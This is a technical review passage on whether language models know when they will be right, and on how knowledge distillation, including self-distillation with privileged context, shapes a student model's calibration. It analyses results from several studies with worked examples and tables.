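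The two models being compared were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics questions, so a probe on Llama's states can predict Qwen's success fairly well by detecting whether Llama itself will succeed. To remove this effect, Ashuach and colleagues kept the probes trained on all questions but tested them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own states predicted its success better than the other model's states did in all nine combinations of a model and a factual dataset, but they gave no advantage in mathematics.

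The reported factual advantage of about 5% means that the target's own probe closes about 5% of the gap between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect 1. In the version of the analysis with the most outside models, the significant differences in AUROC were between 0.015 and 0.034. Dividing these differences by the reported percentages puts both probes between roughly 0.46 and 0.57 on the split factual questions, which is close to chance. Those numbers are averages over all layers, including early ones with little information. At the best layers, the target's own probes reached roughly 0.53 to 0.6. So even probes on a model's own hidden states are poor predictors of which split questions it will get right.

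The advantage also depends on depth. On the factual datasets, it was near zero or slightly negative in the early layers, became reliably positive from about layer 10 to 15, and grew towards the end of the network. Ashuach and colleagues connect this with the retrieval of facts from memory, which builds up over the layers. In a control experiment that fits this explanation, they reduced each question to its names and nouns, and probes on the target's states still kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance AUROC on the factual datasets. Much of the prediction seems to depend on familiarity with particular people and places, which will differ between models with different training data. On MATH the advantage stayed around zero at every depth, and on GSM1K the outside probes were better at most depths.

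A further check added Qwen3-32B, a much larger model. When it was the target, its own states had no advantage on the full test sets. On split questions, they were ahead by 0.022 on TriviaQA and 0.015 on HotpotQA, with no difference on Mintaka. When each probe used its best layer, the TriviaQA difference fell to 0.012, which is not marked as significant in the results table. With Qwen3-32B as an extra outside source for the three smaller models, seven of their nine factual advantages remained significant. A larger model's representation of a question may therefore replace some of what a small model's own states offer.

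### Whether the test creates the advantage

Testing on split questions removes one bias but introduces another, which favors the probe on the target's own states. On these questions, the outside model is wrong whenever the target is right. A probe that has learned to treat signs of the outside model's success as signs of the target's success will therefore rank the questions backwards, as in the second row of the table for A and B. The probe on the target's own states doesn't have this problem, so it could score higher with an AUROC of only 0.5, which it would get from difficulty alone.

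Ashuach and colleagues recognize the reversal and therefore do not train the probes on split questions. An outside probe trained on those questions could match the target's own probe by inverting the outside model's success signal. But their procedure errs in the opposite direction, because the outside probe still treats that signal as evidence that the target is right, when on split questions it is evidence that the target is wrong. The true advantage probably lies between what the two procedures would give.

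In their appendix, they answer a related objection, that split questions are harder and that hard questions might change hidden states in ways that happen to favour the target's own probe. They reply that greater difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the outside probes lost much more. This is a reasonable answer about difficulty, but it doesn't rule out the reversed signal, which would also make the outside probes lose more.

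The null result in mathematics shows that selecting split questions does not automatically produce an advantage, since models split on a quarter of the mathematics questions and no advantage appeared. But this helps only in part, because the reversal can do harm only if the outside model's states contain signs of its own success beyond general difficulty. Before a model has started working on a mathematics problem, its states may contain few such signs, in which case we would expect no advantage in mathematics, whatever explains the advantage on factual questions. The MATH results fit this. The reported percentages imply an AUROC of about 0.66 for both probes when the target is Gemma and about 0.38 for both when it is Llama, as if the two probes were using the same features of the problem. GSM1K adds little evidence because each pair of models has only 142 to 216 split questions.

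Still, the reversal can't create an advantage unless some private knowledge exists. It misleads an outside probe only if the outside model's states contain more about that model's own success than the target's states do, which is itself private knowledge. Each of the three models serves as both target and outside model, so the evidence that some private knowledge exists for factual questions is fairly good. However, part of its measured size may come from the reversal worsening the outside probe's performance.

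A comparison without the reversal gives the same pattern. Ashuach and colleagues also trained probes on an embedding model, which turns text into numbers and does not answer questions, so it has no correct answers of its own that could skew the probe's predictions. On the full test sets, probes on the target's own states did slightly better than probes on the embedding model for facts and no better for mathematics. The small advantage on facts may only mean that the embedding model represents facts less well.

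### What models say about their own chances

Even if hidden states contain a little private knowledge, a model's stated confidence may not reflect it. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to say yes or no to whether they could answer each question. For every pair of models, they checked whether the model that said yes did better than the one that said no. The rank correlation, where 0 means no relation, was 0.037 on general-knowledge questions and vanished when they compared only models of similar accuracy.

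The models' answers mostly followed a shared sense of difficulty, which was accurate mainly in the clear cases. On the general-knowledge questions, the models' judgements of difficulty correlated at 0.591 with the difficulty shown by their results. When Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which nearly all models agreed, the correlation fell to 0.230. The average judgement of all the models also predicted a model's success better than that model's own judgement in six of seven comparisons, even when Moran and Whiting asked the model 20 times. The seventh was practically a tie. For Claude 3 Haiku, the AUROC was 0.750 using the average and 0.622 using the model's own judgement. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.751 and 0.731.

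These results are consistent with the small effects that Kadavath and colleagues and Ashuach and colleagues found. Those studies trained predictors on graded answers, whereas Moran and Whiting took a single yes or no from a model that hadn't been trained to predict whether it would be right, which is too coarse to show a slight difference. Moran and Whiting's result means that, without such training, we shouldn't expect a student's statements about its own chances of being right to be much more accurate than another model's.

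Mathematics appeared to be an exception. Models' stated confidence on math problems did predict which of two equally accurate models would do better, because models trained to reason step by step often solved the problem when asked whether they could solve it. The effect was concentrated in pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model, and it was not significant between two models of the same kind.

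This also explains why Ashuach and colleagues found nothing private in mathematics, since their probes read the hidden states before the model began working on the problem. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes at the same point on competition problems. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the problems' difficulty for humans, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. Noise in the measured success rates may account for some of the difference. Unless it accounts for all of it, the hidden states at that point represent how hard a problem is for people better than how likely the model is to solve it.

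### When the teacher is much stronger

Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size, and the three main models in Ashuach and colleagues' study have between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Models this similar each get some questions right that the other gets wrong. With a stronger teacher, most disagreements are on questions that the teacher gets right and the student gets wrong.

Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers*, sampling eight answers from each model on each of 7,496 MATH problems. The teacher was Qwen3-8B after further training by reinforcement learning, and the students were smaller models from the same family that had not yet been distilled.

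| Student | Teacher has the higher success rate | Equal | Student has the higher success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 77.16% | 19.29% | 3.55% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.52% | 48.80% | 7.68% |

On 23% of the problems, the smaller student never succeeded and the teacher succeeded at least once. The student did better than the teacher on a few problems, but with eight samples, some of those results are probably due to chance.

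This changes the kind of error in a borrowed score. In the example of A and B, A's successes mispredict B's on the split questions, but the errors cancel on average because each model is right on 60 questions. Now suppose a teacher is right on 90 of 100 questions and the student is right on 50 of those 90. A score that is 1 where the teacher is right and 0 where it is wrong is too high for the student by 0.4 on average. It gives a 1 to 40 of the student's 50 errors, so its AUROC on the student's answers is only 0.6. A graded score from the teacher would do better if the teacher were less sure on those 40 questions than on the 50 that both get right.

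When a student and its teacher disagree, the model that is better at the task is right more often, even if that model is the student. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) compares two trained students with their teacher, Kimi K3, on 5,000 chemical reactions. Only the teacher was right on 1,497 reactions and only the 8-billion-parameter student on 765. In the comparison with the 27-billion-parameter student, only the teacher was right on 288 and only the student on 1,396. The teacher's accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 42.8% for the smaller student and 79.6% for the larger one, so scores calibrated for the teacher would be too high on average for the smaller student and too low for the larger one. The scores would also be poor at ranking the students' answers by how likely they are to be right. Even a perfect score for the teacher, with 1 for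 every reaction it got right and 0 for the rest, would have an AUROC of 0.68 on the larger student's answers and 0.56 on the smaller student's.

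## Students trained to match a teacher's probabilities

Confidence scores that match the teacher's answers are a poor match for the student's answers when the two models disagree. This mismatch is smallest when the student learns the teacher's full probability distribution over the possible answers, because the student's answer and its confidence then come from the same probabilities.

### Where the loss is lowest

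The distillation loss is the cross-entropy between the teacher's distribution q and the student's distribution π, and it splits into two parts:

−Σ q(a) log π(a) = −Σ q(a) log q(a) + Σ q(a) log [q(a)/π(a)].

The first part is the teacher's entropy, which doesn't depend on the student. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when π = q. Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three options. A student with the same probabilities has a loss of 0.80, and a student with 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.97, even though its most likely option is the same.

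Training also moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities. A model computes a number called a logit for each option, then converts the logits into probabilities. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) gives the gradient of the loss for option a's logit as π(a) − q(a), where π(a) is the student's probability for the option and q(a) is the teacher's. Each training step therefore raises the logit if the student's probability is below the teacher's and lowers it if it is above.

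### Why a classifier's confidence follows its answer

A classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability. A student that copies the teacher's distribution exactly gives the same answers with the same confidence, so it is right and wrong on the same questions and has the same ECE.

A student too weak to copy its teacher exactly can still become less confident as it becomes less accurate. Suppose a teacher sorts photographs of wolves and huskies, half of each. It always gives 0.9 to one animal and 0.1 to the other, and is right 90% of the time. The student can't tell the animals apart, so it must give every photograph the same distribution. The loss is lowest when that distribution is the average of the teacher's distributions, which is 0.5 for each animal. The student is then right half the time with a confidence of 0.5, so it is much less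 accurate than the teacher but still calibrated.

Now suppose the teacher is a language model that writes the animal's name followed by "90% sure". The same student learns to write each name half the time, and to write "90% sure" after either name because the teacher always does. It is right half the time with a stated confidence of 0.9, for an ECE of 0.4. The student has again minimized its loss, which trains it to write "90% sure" as often as the teacher does, regardless of how often the student names the animal correctly. Its token probabilities are still calibrated, at 0.5 for each name, but its verbalized confidence is not. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy can widen further if the teacher has the answer in its privileged context.

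The classifier example depends on the teacher's probabilities being right on average within each group of inputs that the student treats alike. The best the student can do for such a group is to average the teacher's distributions, so any average error in them carries over to the student. A teacher can be calibrated overall and still fail this condition. For example, a model's confidence in birth dates may be right on average but far too high for people of some nationalities.

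### Calibrated and overconfident teachers

Hebbalaguppe, Baranwal and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration Transfer via Knowledge Distillation*, work out a simple case in which a linear teacher and a linear student choose between two classes. A share α of the student's loss comes from the teacher's probabilities and the rest from the true labels. When there are at least as many training examples as input features, the student's weights converge to approximately

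αW + 4(1 − α)(XXᵀ)⁻¹XY,

where W is the teacher's weights, X is the matrix of training inputs and Y holds the labels (0 or 1) minus ½. When α is close to 1, the student's weights are nearly the teacher's, so its calibration is too.

They also state a theorem that a student is calibrated if and only if its teacher is. But "calibrated" here means only that the predicted probabilities add up to the number of positive examples. A classifier that gives 0.9 to half the examples and 0.1 to the other half would pass this test even if both halves were positive 50% of the time. The theorem also assumes a linear student with the same capacity as its teacher, so it doesn't cover weaker students.

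Their experiments are better evidence. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, they trained the teacher in the ordinary way and with several methods meant to improve calibration. They then distilled each version into a student with a quarter as many parameters.

| Teacher's training | Teacher's ECE | Student's ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.130 | 0.152 |
| CPC | 0.107 | 0.090 |
| MMCE | 0.056 | 0.020 |
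| MixUp | 0.048 | 0.012 |
| AdaFocal | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| MDCA | 0.016 | 0.010 |

Better-calibrated teachers had better-calibrated students. The same student network had an ECE of 0.112 when trained without a teacher, so distillation from the ordinary teacher made its calibration worse. The results were similar when a small teacher trained a larger student. They were more mixed for DistilBERT, a small language model that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. Its ECE was 0.027 without a teacher and as low as 0.014 with a calibrated one, but it rose to 0.053 when the teacher had been trained with label smoothing, which moves the same amount of probability away from the correct class on every example.

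The other half of the theorem did not always hold in practice. The ordinary teacher had an ECE of 0.130, but when it trained a student with a different architecture, the student's ECE was only 0.061. The true labels in the student's loss may have corrected some of the teacher's overconfidence.

Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, used a badly overconfident language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the teacher on five-option algebra problems. The student was DeBERTa-v3-base, an 86-million-parameter classifier. They also trained a probe on the teacher's hidden states to predict the correct option, and used its probabilities as targets for a second student.

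| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% |
| Student trained on the teacher's probabilities | 48% | 26.6% |
| Probe on the teacher's hidden states | 52% | 50.3% |
| Student trained on the probe's probabilities | 35.5% | 29.4% |

The first student was overconfident by 21 percentage points, compared with 30 for its teacher. The second was overconfident by 6 points, compared with 2 for the probe. Changing only the targets removed most of the student's overconfidence, but a student trained on a nearly calibrated source can still be less well calibrated than that source.

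Three details limit what one can conclude. True labels made up 30% of the loss for both students, so neither was trained only to copy its targets. Brown and Russell compare only average confidence with average accuracy, as weak a test as the theorem's. Guessing among the five options would give 20% accuracy, so neither student learned much algebra. A student trained on the true labels alone reached 29.3%.

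Better targets can also help a student's confidence separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a BERT teacher to spread its probability more widely on examples it found hard. When the teacher's top class was still wrong, they moved some of that class's probability to the correct one. For example, if the teacher gives 0.8 to a wrong class and 0.1 to the right one, their rule moves 0.4, leaving 0.4 and 0.5. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' messages in 77 categories, the AUROC of the student's confidence rose from 0.83 to 0.92. The first change alone gave 0.90 and the second 0.88. Some of this gain comes from the true labels, which both changes use. The smaller of their two students also became much more accurate on this dataset (91% against 81%), so the AUROCs may be based on quite different sets of errors.

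### When the teacher is much stronger

The six CIFAR-100 students in Hebbalaguppe and colleagues' table were all within five percentage points of their teachers' accuracy. Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, also used CIFAR-100, but some of the accuracy gaps between teacher and student were wider. They distilled four teachers into a network with about 2.6 million parameters and left the true labels out of the loss. The table gives overconfidence as average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, so a negative number means underconfidence.

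| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Teacher's overconfidence | Student's accuracy | Student's overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 92.2% | −0.3 | 82.8% | 3.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.5% | 1.2 | 82.8% | 4.7 |
| ResNet152V2 | 82.6% | 6.2 | 82.0% | 6.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.0% | −2.9 | 79.6% | −3.1 |

The last two teachers were only slightly more accurate than their students, and the students matched their teachers' overconfidence or underconfidence almost exactly. The first two teachers were about nine points more accurate than their students, and those students were 3.5 to 3.8 points more overconfident than their teachers. With ConvNeXt-Large, accuracy fell by 9.3 points from teacher to student, but confidence fell by only 5.5. In the example of the wolves and huskies, accuracy and confidence fall by the same amount.

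Memorization may explain the difference. CIFAR-100 has only 50,000 training images, and Medina and colleagues had fine-tuned the teachers on those images. A student can learn to reproduce a teacher's high confidence on familiar images without learning the features that make the teacher accurate on new ones.

Results from language models with far more data fit this explanation. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) treated the next token as the class to predict and measured how often a model's most probable token was the actual next one. It distilled teachers of different sizes, with ECEs between 0.004 and 0.006, into students with 198 million parameters, using text the teachers had not been trained on. Students trained on the full probabilities were well calibrated against the real text, apart from small deviations at very low and very high confidence.

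Busbridge and colleagues also compared the student's confidence directly with the teacher's. The two matched where the student was confident. Where the student was less confident, its confidence fell below the teacher's, and this gap grew with the size of the teacher. They call this underconfidence and suggest that the student had trouble learning those parts of the distribution. But the student is underconfident only relative to the teacher. It predicts the real text less accurately than a large teacher does, so it should also be less confident if it is well calibrated. Copying the teacher's confidence would have made it overconfident.

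But a more capable teacher doesn't always improve the student's predictions. Busbridge and colleagues found that the divergence between student and teacher kept growing as the teacher improved, and that beyond some point a better teacher produced a worse student. Calibration can also get worse on harder tasks. On ImageNet, a much larger set of images, Medina and colleagues blended pairs of training images and gave the true labels a small weight in the loss. The student's ECE was lower than the teacher's with three of the four teachers, but with ConvNeXt-Tiny it was 0.194, compared with the teacher's 0.152.

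The choice of loss also matters more when the student can't match the teacher. Some distillation methods minimize the reverse KL divergence, Σ π(a) log [π(a)/q(a)], where π is the student's distribution and q is the teacher's. It is also zero when the distributions are equal. Suppose the student can't distinguish two equally common kinds of question with the same two options, and the teacher correctly gives the first option a probability of 0.99 on one kind and 0.5 on the other. The usual loss leads the student to the ordinary average, 0.745, which is how often the first option is right. The reverse loss leads it to the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. This is about 0.91, so the student would be overconfident even though its teacher was perfectly calibrated. Busbridge and colleagues distilled a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher into a 546-million-parameter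 student with each loss. They didn't compare calibration, but the student predicted real text better with the usual loss (a cross-entropy of 2.42 against 2.70).

### One sampled response per prompt

Developers who have only the teacher's text often train the student on a single response to each prompt. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, argue that this makes the student's distribution too narrow, because the student learns one likely response and misses the rest of the teacher's distribution. When they distilled GPT-2 into a smaller version, DistilGPT2, on biomedical questions, the students' responses varied less than the teacher's.

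They recommend using several responses per prompt and prove how much this helps for linear regression. If the teacher's numerical answer has noise with variance σ², the average of k independent answers has variance σ²/k. The student's fitted parameters are a linear function of these averages, so the variance between separately trained students also falls as 1/k.

This proof concerns the noise in the targets, not the width of the student's distribution. Averaging numbers removes the teacher's spread from the targets, but a student of a language model should reproduce that spread. With text, one can train on the k responses separately. The share that give a particular answer then estimates the teacher's probability q for that answer, with variance q(1 − q)/k. If q is 0.7, the typical error is 0.46 with one response and 0.20 with five. In Cui and Pei's experiment, going from one response to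 five raised the average similarity between the students' answers and the reference answers from 0.319 to 0.353.

Noisy targets don't by themselves make the student's distribution narrow. If the teacher gives response y with probability q(y) and the student gives it with probability π(y), the student's loss on a sampled response is −log π(y). Averaged over the teacher's possible responses, the loss is −Σ q(y) log π(y). This is the same cross-entropy as with full probabilities, so it is lowest when π = q.

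The student's distribution collapses only if the student fits each prompt separately. If the teacher answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time on 1,000 similar prompts, one sample per prompt gives about 700 A's and 300 B's. A student that learns what the prompts have in common minimizes its loss by giving A a probability of 0.7. If it instead memorizes each prompt, it can reach a lower training loss by giving A a probability of 1 on the prompts where the teacher's sample was A and 0 on the rest.

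In ordinary training, language models learn from single samples without collapse. Each position in a text has only one actual next token, yet the teacher models in Busbridge and colleagues' study, trained on such text, were almost perfectly calibrated. A model rarely sees the same long context twice, so it has to learn from what different contexts share.

Anshumann and colleagues distilled a 3-billion-parameter teacher into 300-million-parameter students on 10 billion tokens of text. At each position, some students received the teacher's full probabilities, some received tokens sampled from those probabilities, and others received only the most probable tokens.

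| Target at each position | Average number of different tokens | ECE | Loss on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | Whole vocabulary | 0.007 | 2.75 |
| Sampled tokens | 12.1 | 0.008 | 2.75 |
| Sampled tokens | 2.4 | 0.010 | 2.77 |
| Most probable tokens | 12 | 0.047 | 2.87 |
| Most probable tokens | 3 | 0.106 | 3.04 |

Training on a few tokens sampled from the teacher's distribution kept the student's calibration nearly intact, while training on only the teacher's three most probable tokens raised ECE to 0.106. If the kept tokens have a total teacher probability of s, the gradient for each is sπ(a) − q(a), where π(a) is the student's probability and q(a) is the teacher's. This is zero at π(a) = q(a)/s, so the student learns probabilities that are too high. For example, if the teacher gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the student learns 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125.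 With sampling, rare tokens appear in the targets about as often as they should, so the errors average out over many positions.

The argument for sampled text depends on drawing the responses at the teacher's own probabilities. Developers often lower the sampling temperature, which makes sampling favour likely tokens more strongly. For a choice between two tokens, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so 0.7 and 0.3 become about 0.84 and 0.16. The student's optimum shifts to these sharper values. Training on only the most probable token goes further, and Busbridge and colleagues found that it made students overconfident. The beam search in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* has a similar problem because it doesn't sample in proportion to probability.

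Cui and Pei's own classification experiments show the effect of always using the teacher's top answer as the training label. On Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest type from maps, a logistic-regression student trained this way was almost as accurate as its teacher (71.7% against 71.8%), but its average entropy was only about half as large (0.408 against 0.800). They don't count this difference as significant because the ranges of one standard deviation around the two averages overlap. But those ranges describe how much entropy varies between examples. With 10,000 test examples, the averages are precise enough that chance can't explain a difference this large.

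Their evidence on single samples from language models is more mixed. They prove that students will on average have no more entropy than the teacher, but the proof assumes that the average of the students' distributions has no more entropy than the teacher's, and the conclusion follows almost directly from that. The assumption held on more than 99.9% of prompts in their tests, which used the variation between responses to approximate entropy. But if single samples were the only cause of narrowing, different students would learn different responses, and their distributions should average out to the teacher's. If the average is also narrower, something else is probably contributing, such as the student's limited capacity.

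Two of their other results are evidence against a general collapse. When 20 students trained on the same set of teacher responses, each student's responses varied slightly more than the teacher's. Cui and Pei say their theorem doesn't apply here because the teacher's responses were fixed, but what one student learns doesn't depend on whether other students received the same responses. In the second result, raising the teacher's temperature from 0.5 to 2.0, still with one response per prompt, increased the average distance between a student's responses to the same prompt from 0.666 to 0.686. The students therefore picked up at least a little of the extra variety from the training set as a whole.

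The students were much worse at learning which prompts the teacher was unsure about. At a temperature of 0.5, variation in the teacher's responses explained 9.5% of the differences between prompts in the student's variation, and at 2.0 only 5.6%. In the experiment that varied the number of responses per prompt, using five raised this share from 7.1% to 13.8%. Extra responses may therefore help most with discrimination, the ability to tell uncertain questions from certain ones. With five responses per prompt, even a student that memorizes every prompt will learn intermediate probabilities, such as 0.6 or 0.8.

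### More data and new questions

More training data improves calibration only if the targets are unbiased. When Busbridge and colleagues increased the training text for their 198-million-parameter students from about 4 billion tokens to at least 128 billion, calibration against the real text improved for students trained on the teacher's full probabilities but worsened for those trained on its most probable token, because the extra data brought them closer to the wrong optimum.

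With enough data, a student larger than its teacher matches the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that such students could predict real text better than their teachers when data was limited, but that this advantage disappeared as distillation data grew. The student would then also take on any miscalibration in the teacher. A smaller student can't match its teacher however much data it receives, although more data makes it less able to memorize individual examples.

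The loss requires no true labels, so running the teacher on new inputs produces extra training data. Medina and colleagues did this on CIFAR-100 by blending pairs of training images and using the teacher's probabilities for the blends as targets. With ConvNeXt-Large as the teacher, the student's accuracy rose from 82.8% to 86.3%, and its overconfidence fell from 3.5 points to 1.2. The researchers attribute the improvement to smoother behaviour between training examples, but it is also consistent with the idea that new inputs limit memorization.

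The same approach could prepare a student for a new kind of question, since unlabelled questions are usually easy to collect. But the student would learn the teacher's confidence on those questions whether or not it was justified, so researchers would first have to check the teacher's calibration on a graded sample of them.

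## Students whose teacher has seen the answer

In self-distillation, the teacher may have a worked solution in its privileged context. A student that copies this teacher's confidence sounds as sure as a model that can see the solution, although the student will have to answer without it. Zhang and colleagues at Salesforce argue that this makes distilled models overconfident, and they propose a way to prevent it.

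### How the loss reaches the confidence score

In their setup, the model reads a question x and writes a response y in two parts. The first part, a, contains the reasoning and the final answer. The second, c, is a line such as "Confidence: 0.85". The student writes the whole response from x alone. The same model then reads that response with the privileged context z added to its prompt, and its token probabilities on this second reading serve as the teacher's. The loss is

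Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, z, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ).

This is the reverse KL divergence, summed over every token of the response, including those of the confidence line. No term compares the stated confidence with the correctness of the answer.

Zhang and colleagues study two methods that give the teacher different context. SDFT (self-distillation fine-tuning) gives the teacher a reference answer from the dataset. SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization) samples several answers from the student and gives the teacher one that passed an automatic check. In the SDFT prompt for tool use, the reference answer ends with "Confidence: 1.0". The teacher may therefore favour 1.0 because it has been given the answer or because the prompt contains an example with that number. Deleting only that line would separate the two causes.

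The teacher could in principle use its context to grade the student. If the context gives Canberra as the answer and the student has written Sydney, the teacher could put its probability on a confidence of 0. If it reliably chose 0 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones, its confidence targets would be correct on average. The overconfidence that Zhang and colleagues describe arises only if the teacher writes the confidence of someone who has the solution, without checking the student's answer against it.

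### The teacher's success rate as a target

Let R be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The student's success rate is μ(x) = P(R = 1 | x), and the teacher's is μ_T(x, z) = P(R = 1 | x, z). Zhang and colleagues prove three propositions about these quantities.

If the context z carries information about correctness that the question x doesn't, no function of x alone can equal μ_T(x, z), so the student can't work out the teacher's success rate from the question. Its best guess under squared error is the average over contexts, E[μ_T(x, Z) | x]. By the law of total expectation, this average is μ(x), the student's own success rate. The remaining error is the variance of μ_T across contexts.

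According to the second, the teacher's responses have lower entropy on average than responses based on the question alone.

The third assumes that the contexts are helpful, meaning that the average of μ_T(x, Z) is at least μ(x) for every question and above it for some. The target is then too high on average. This follows almost directly from the assumption, so the important question is whether real training contexts satisfy it.

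The average equals μ(x) in the first proposition but exceeds it in the third because the contexts are chosen differently. Suppose the student answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and the teacher sees one of the student's attempts and always copies its answer. The teacher's success rate is 1 when the attempt is right and 0 when it is wrong. If we draw the attempt at random, the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, which is the student's own rate, and the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If we show the teacher only correct attempts, as SDPO does, the average is 1, which is 0.4 too high. A question that the student gets right 10% of the time would also have a target of 1, as long as one of the sampled attempts was correct, so the target doesn't distinguish hard questions from easy ones.

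In this example, the student answers exactly as the teacher does on average over random contexts. The first proposition requires this, but a real model may behave differently. For instance, a model that reads a wrong solution may do worse than it would with no solution, and then the teacher's average rate would not match the student's rate even over random contexts.

An inflated target would also be harmless if the student learned the teacher's answers as well as its confidence, because the student would then be right every time. But the confidence is much easier to learn, because "1.0" is the same string for every question while the correct answer changes.

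### Whether the student's distribution must narrow

The second proposition rests on the identity H(A | X, Z) = H(A | X) − I(A; Z | X), where H is entropy, A is the response, X is the question, Z is the context, and I(A; Z | X) is the information Z gives about A beyond what X gives. Zhang and colleagues argue that matching the teacher's narrower distribution forces the student to become artificially sure, which they call entropy collapse. The identity doesn't imply this, because it describes the teacher's distribution and not the student that results from training.

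With the usual KL divergence, the student can end up more uncertain than its teacher. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove that the best student that can't see the teacher's extra context gives each token the teacher's probability averaged over contexts. This averaged distribution has at least as much entropy as the teacher's distributions have on average. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, derive the same optimum and show that the remaining loss, which training can't remove, equals the information the context gives about the next token.

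The reverse KL divergence can instead make the student more certain than its teacher. In the earlier example, the teacher gives an option a probability of 0.99 in one case and 0.5 in the other. If the two cases are equally common contexts for the same question, the teacher's average entropy is 0.37. The usual loss gives the student an entropy of 0.57, and the reverse loss gives it 0.31. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, find more generally that the usual loss raises the student's entropy above the teacher's, while the reverse loss lowers it unless the teacher is too hard to imitate. In self-distillation, the loss settings that worked best offset the narrowing caused by the privileged context.

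Even the reverse loss doesn't always make the student more confident. If the teacher gives an option a probability of 0.9 under one context and 0.1 under the other, both losses lead the student to 0.5. But if every context is a correct solution, the contexts mostly point to the same answer, and either loss will make the student more confident. The selection of contexts, which the third proposition describes, may therefore also cause much of the narrowing.

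Hossain and colleagues measured when lacking the reference solution matters most. They cut off Qwen3-1.7B's attempts at mathematics problems partway through and let the model continue with or without the solution. When the original attempt had ended in a wrong answer, the model reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. When the original attempt had ended correctly, the figures were 99% and 95%. The confidence a teacher justifiably has after seeing the solution is therefore most misleading on the attempts that the student gets wrong.

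Students can also copy the teacher's references to its evidence. A model that Yang and colleagues trained this way wrote "the reference solution says" when its prompt contained no solution. These mentions became more frequent over 100 training steps, while accuracy on held-out questions peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. In a control experiment in *DAPD* (2026), giving the student's side a full completion to read, as the teacher's side already had, reduced the unsupported confidence without hurting performance. This supports the view that the difference in information causes the unsupported confidence.

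### Confidence rises, but accuracy rises more

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice chemistry questions, which they call science questions, and on tool use, where the model must choose the right call to a software tool. The table gives mean confidence, followed in brackets by the overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy in percentage points.

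| Model and task | Before distillation | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 0.897 (58.7) | 0.972 (48.1) | 0.935 (12.9) |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 0.971 (32.4) | 0.996 (32.0) | 0.973 (31.1) |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 0.831 (49.3) | 0.882 (43.0) | 0.949 (31.9) |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 0.911 (36.7) | 0.981 (30.5) | 0.985 (30.5) |

The paper's own figures show that distillation narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy in all eight comparisons, contrary to the paper's claim that it widens the gap and makes overconfidence worse. Mean confidence rose in every comparison, but accuracy rose more. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, SDFT raised confidence by 7.5 points and accuracy by 18.1, from 31.0% to 49.1%. ECE and the Brier score also improved in every comparison.

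The evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. Before distillation, the students' confidence was already higher than their accuracy would be afterward. Learning to be calibrated should therefore have made them less confident, but all eight became more confident.

Miscalibration can also arise without privileged context. Zhang and colleagues trained the same models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers and has no teacher. These models had ECEs between 0.169 and 0.353, higher than SDPO's in three of the four settings. Training that rewards only correct answers seems to leave models about as miscalibrated as distillation from a teacher that has seen the solution.

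The researchers measure discrimination with strict pairwise ranking (SPR), the chance that a correct answer has a strictly higher score than an incorrect one. Unlike AUROC, SPR gives no credit for ties, so a model that always states 1.0 has an SPR of 0. After SDFT, Qwen3-8B's SPR on tool use fell from 0.396 to 0.085. Ties probably caused most of this drop, since mean confidence was 0.996. In the other three settings, SPR fell for Olmo on science questions (0.488 to 0.397) but rose for Qwen on science questions (0.307 to 0.387) and for Olmo on tool use (0.351 to 0.503). With SDPO, SPR rose in all four settings.

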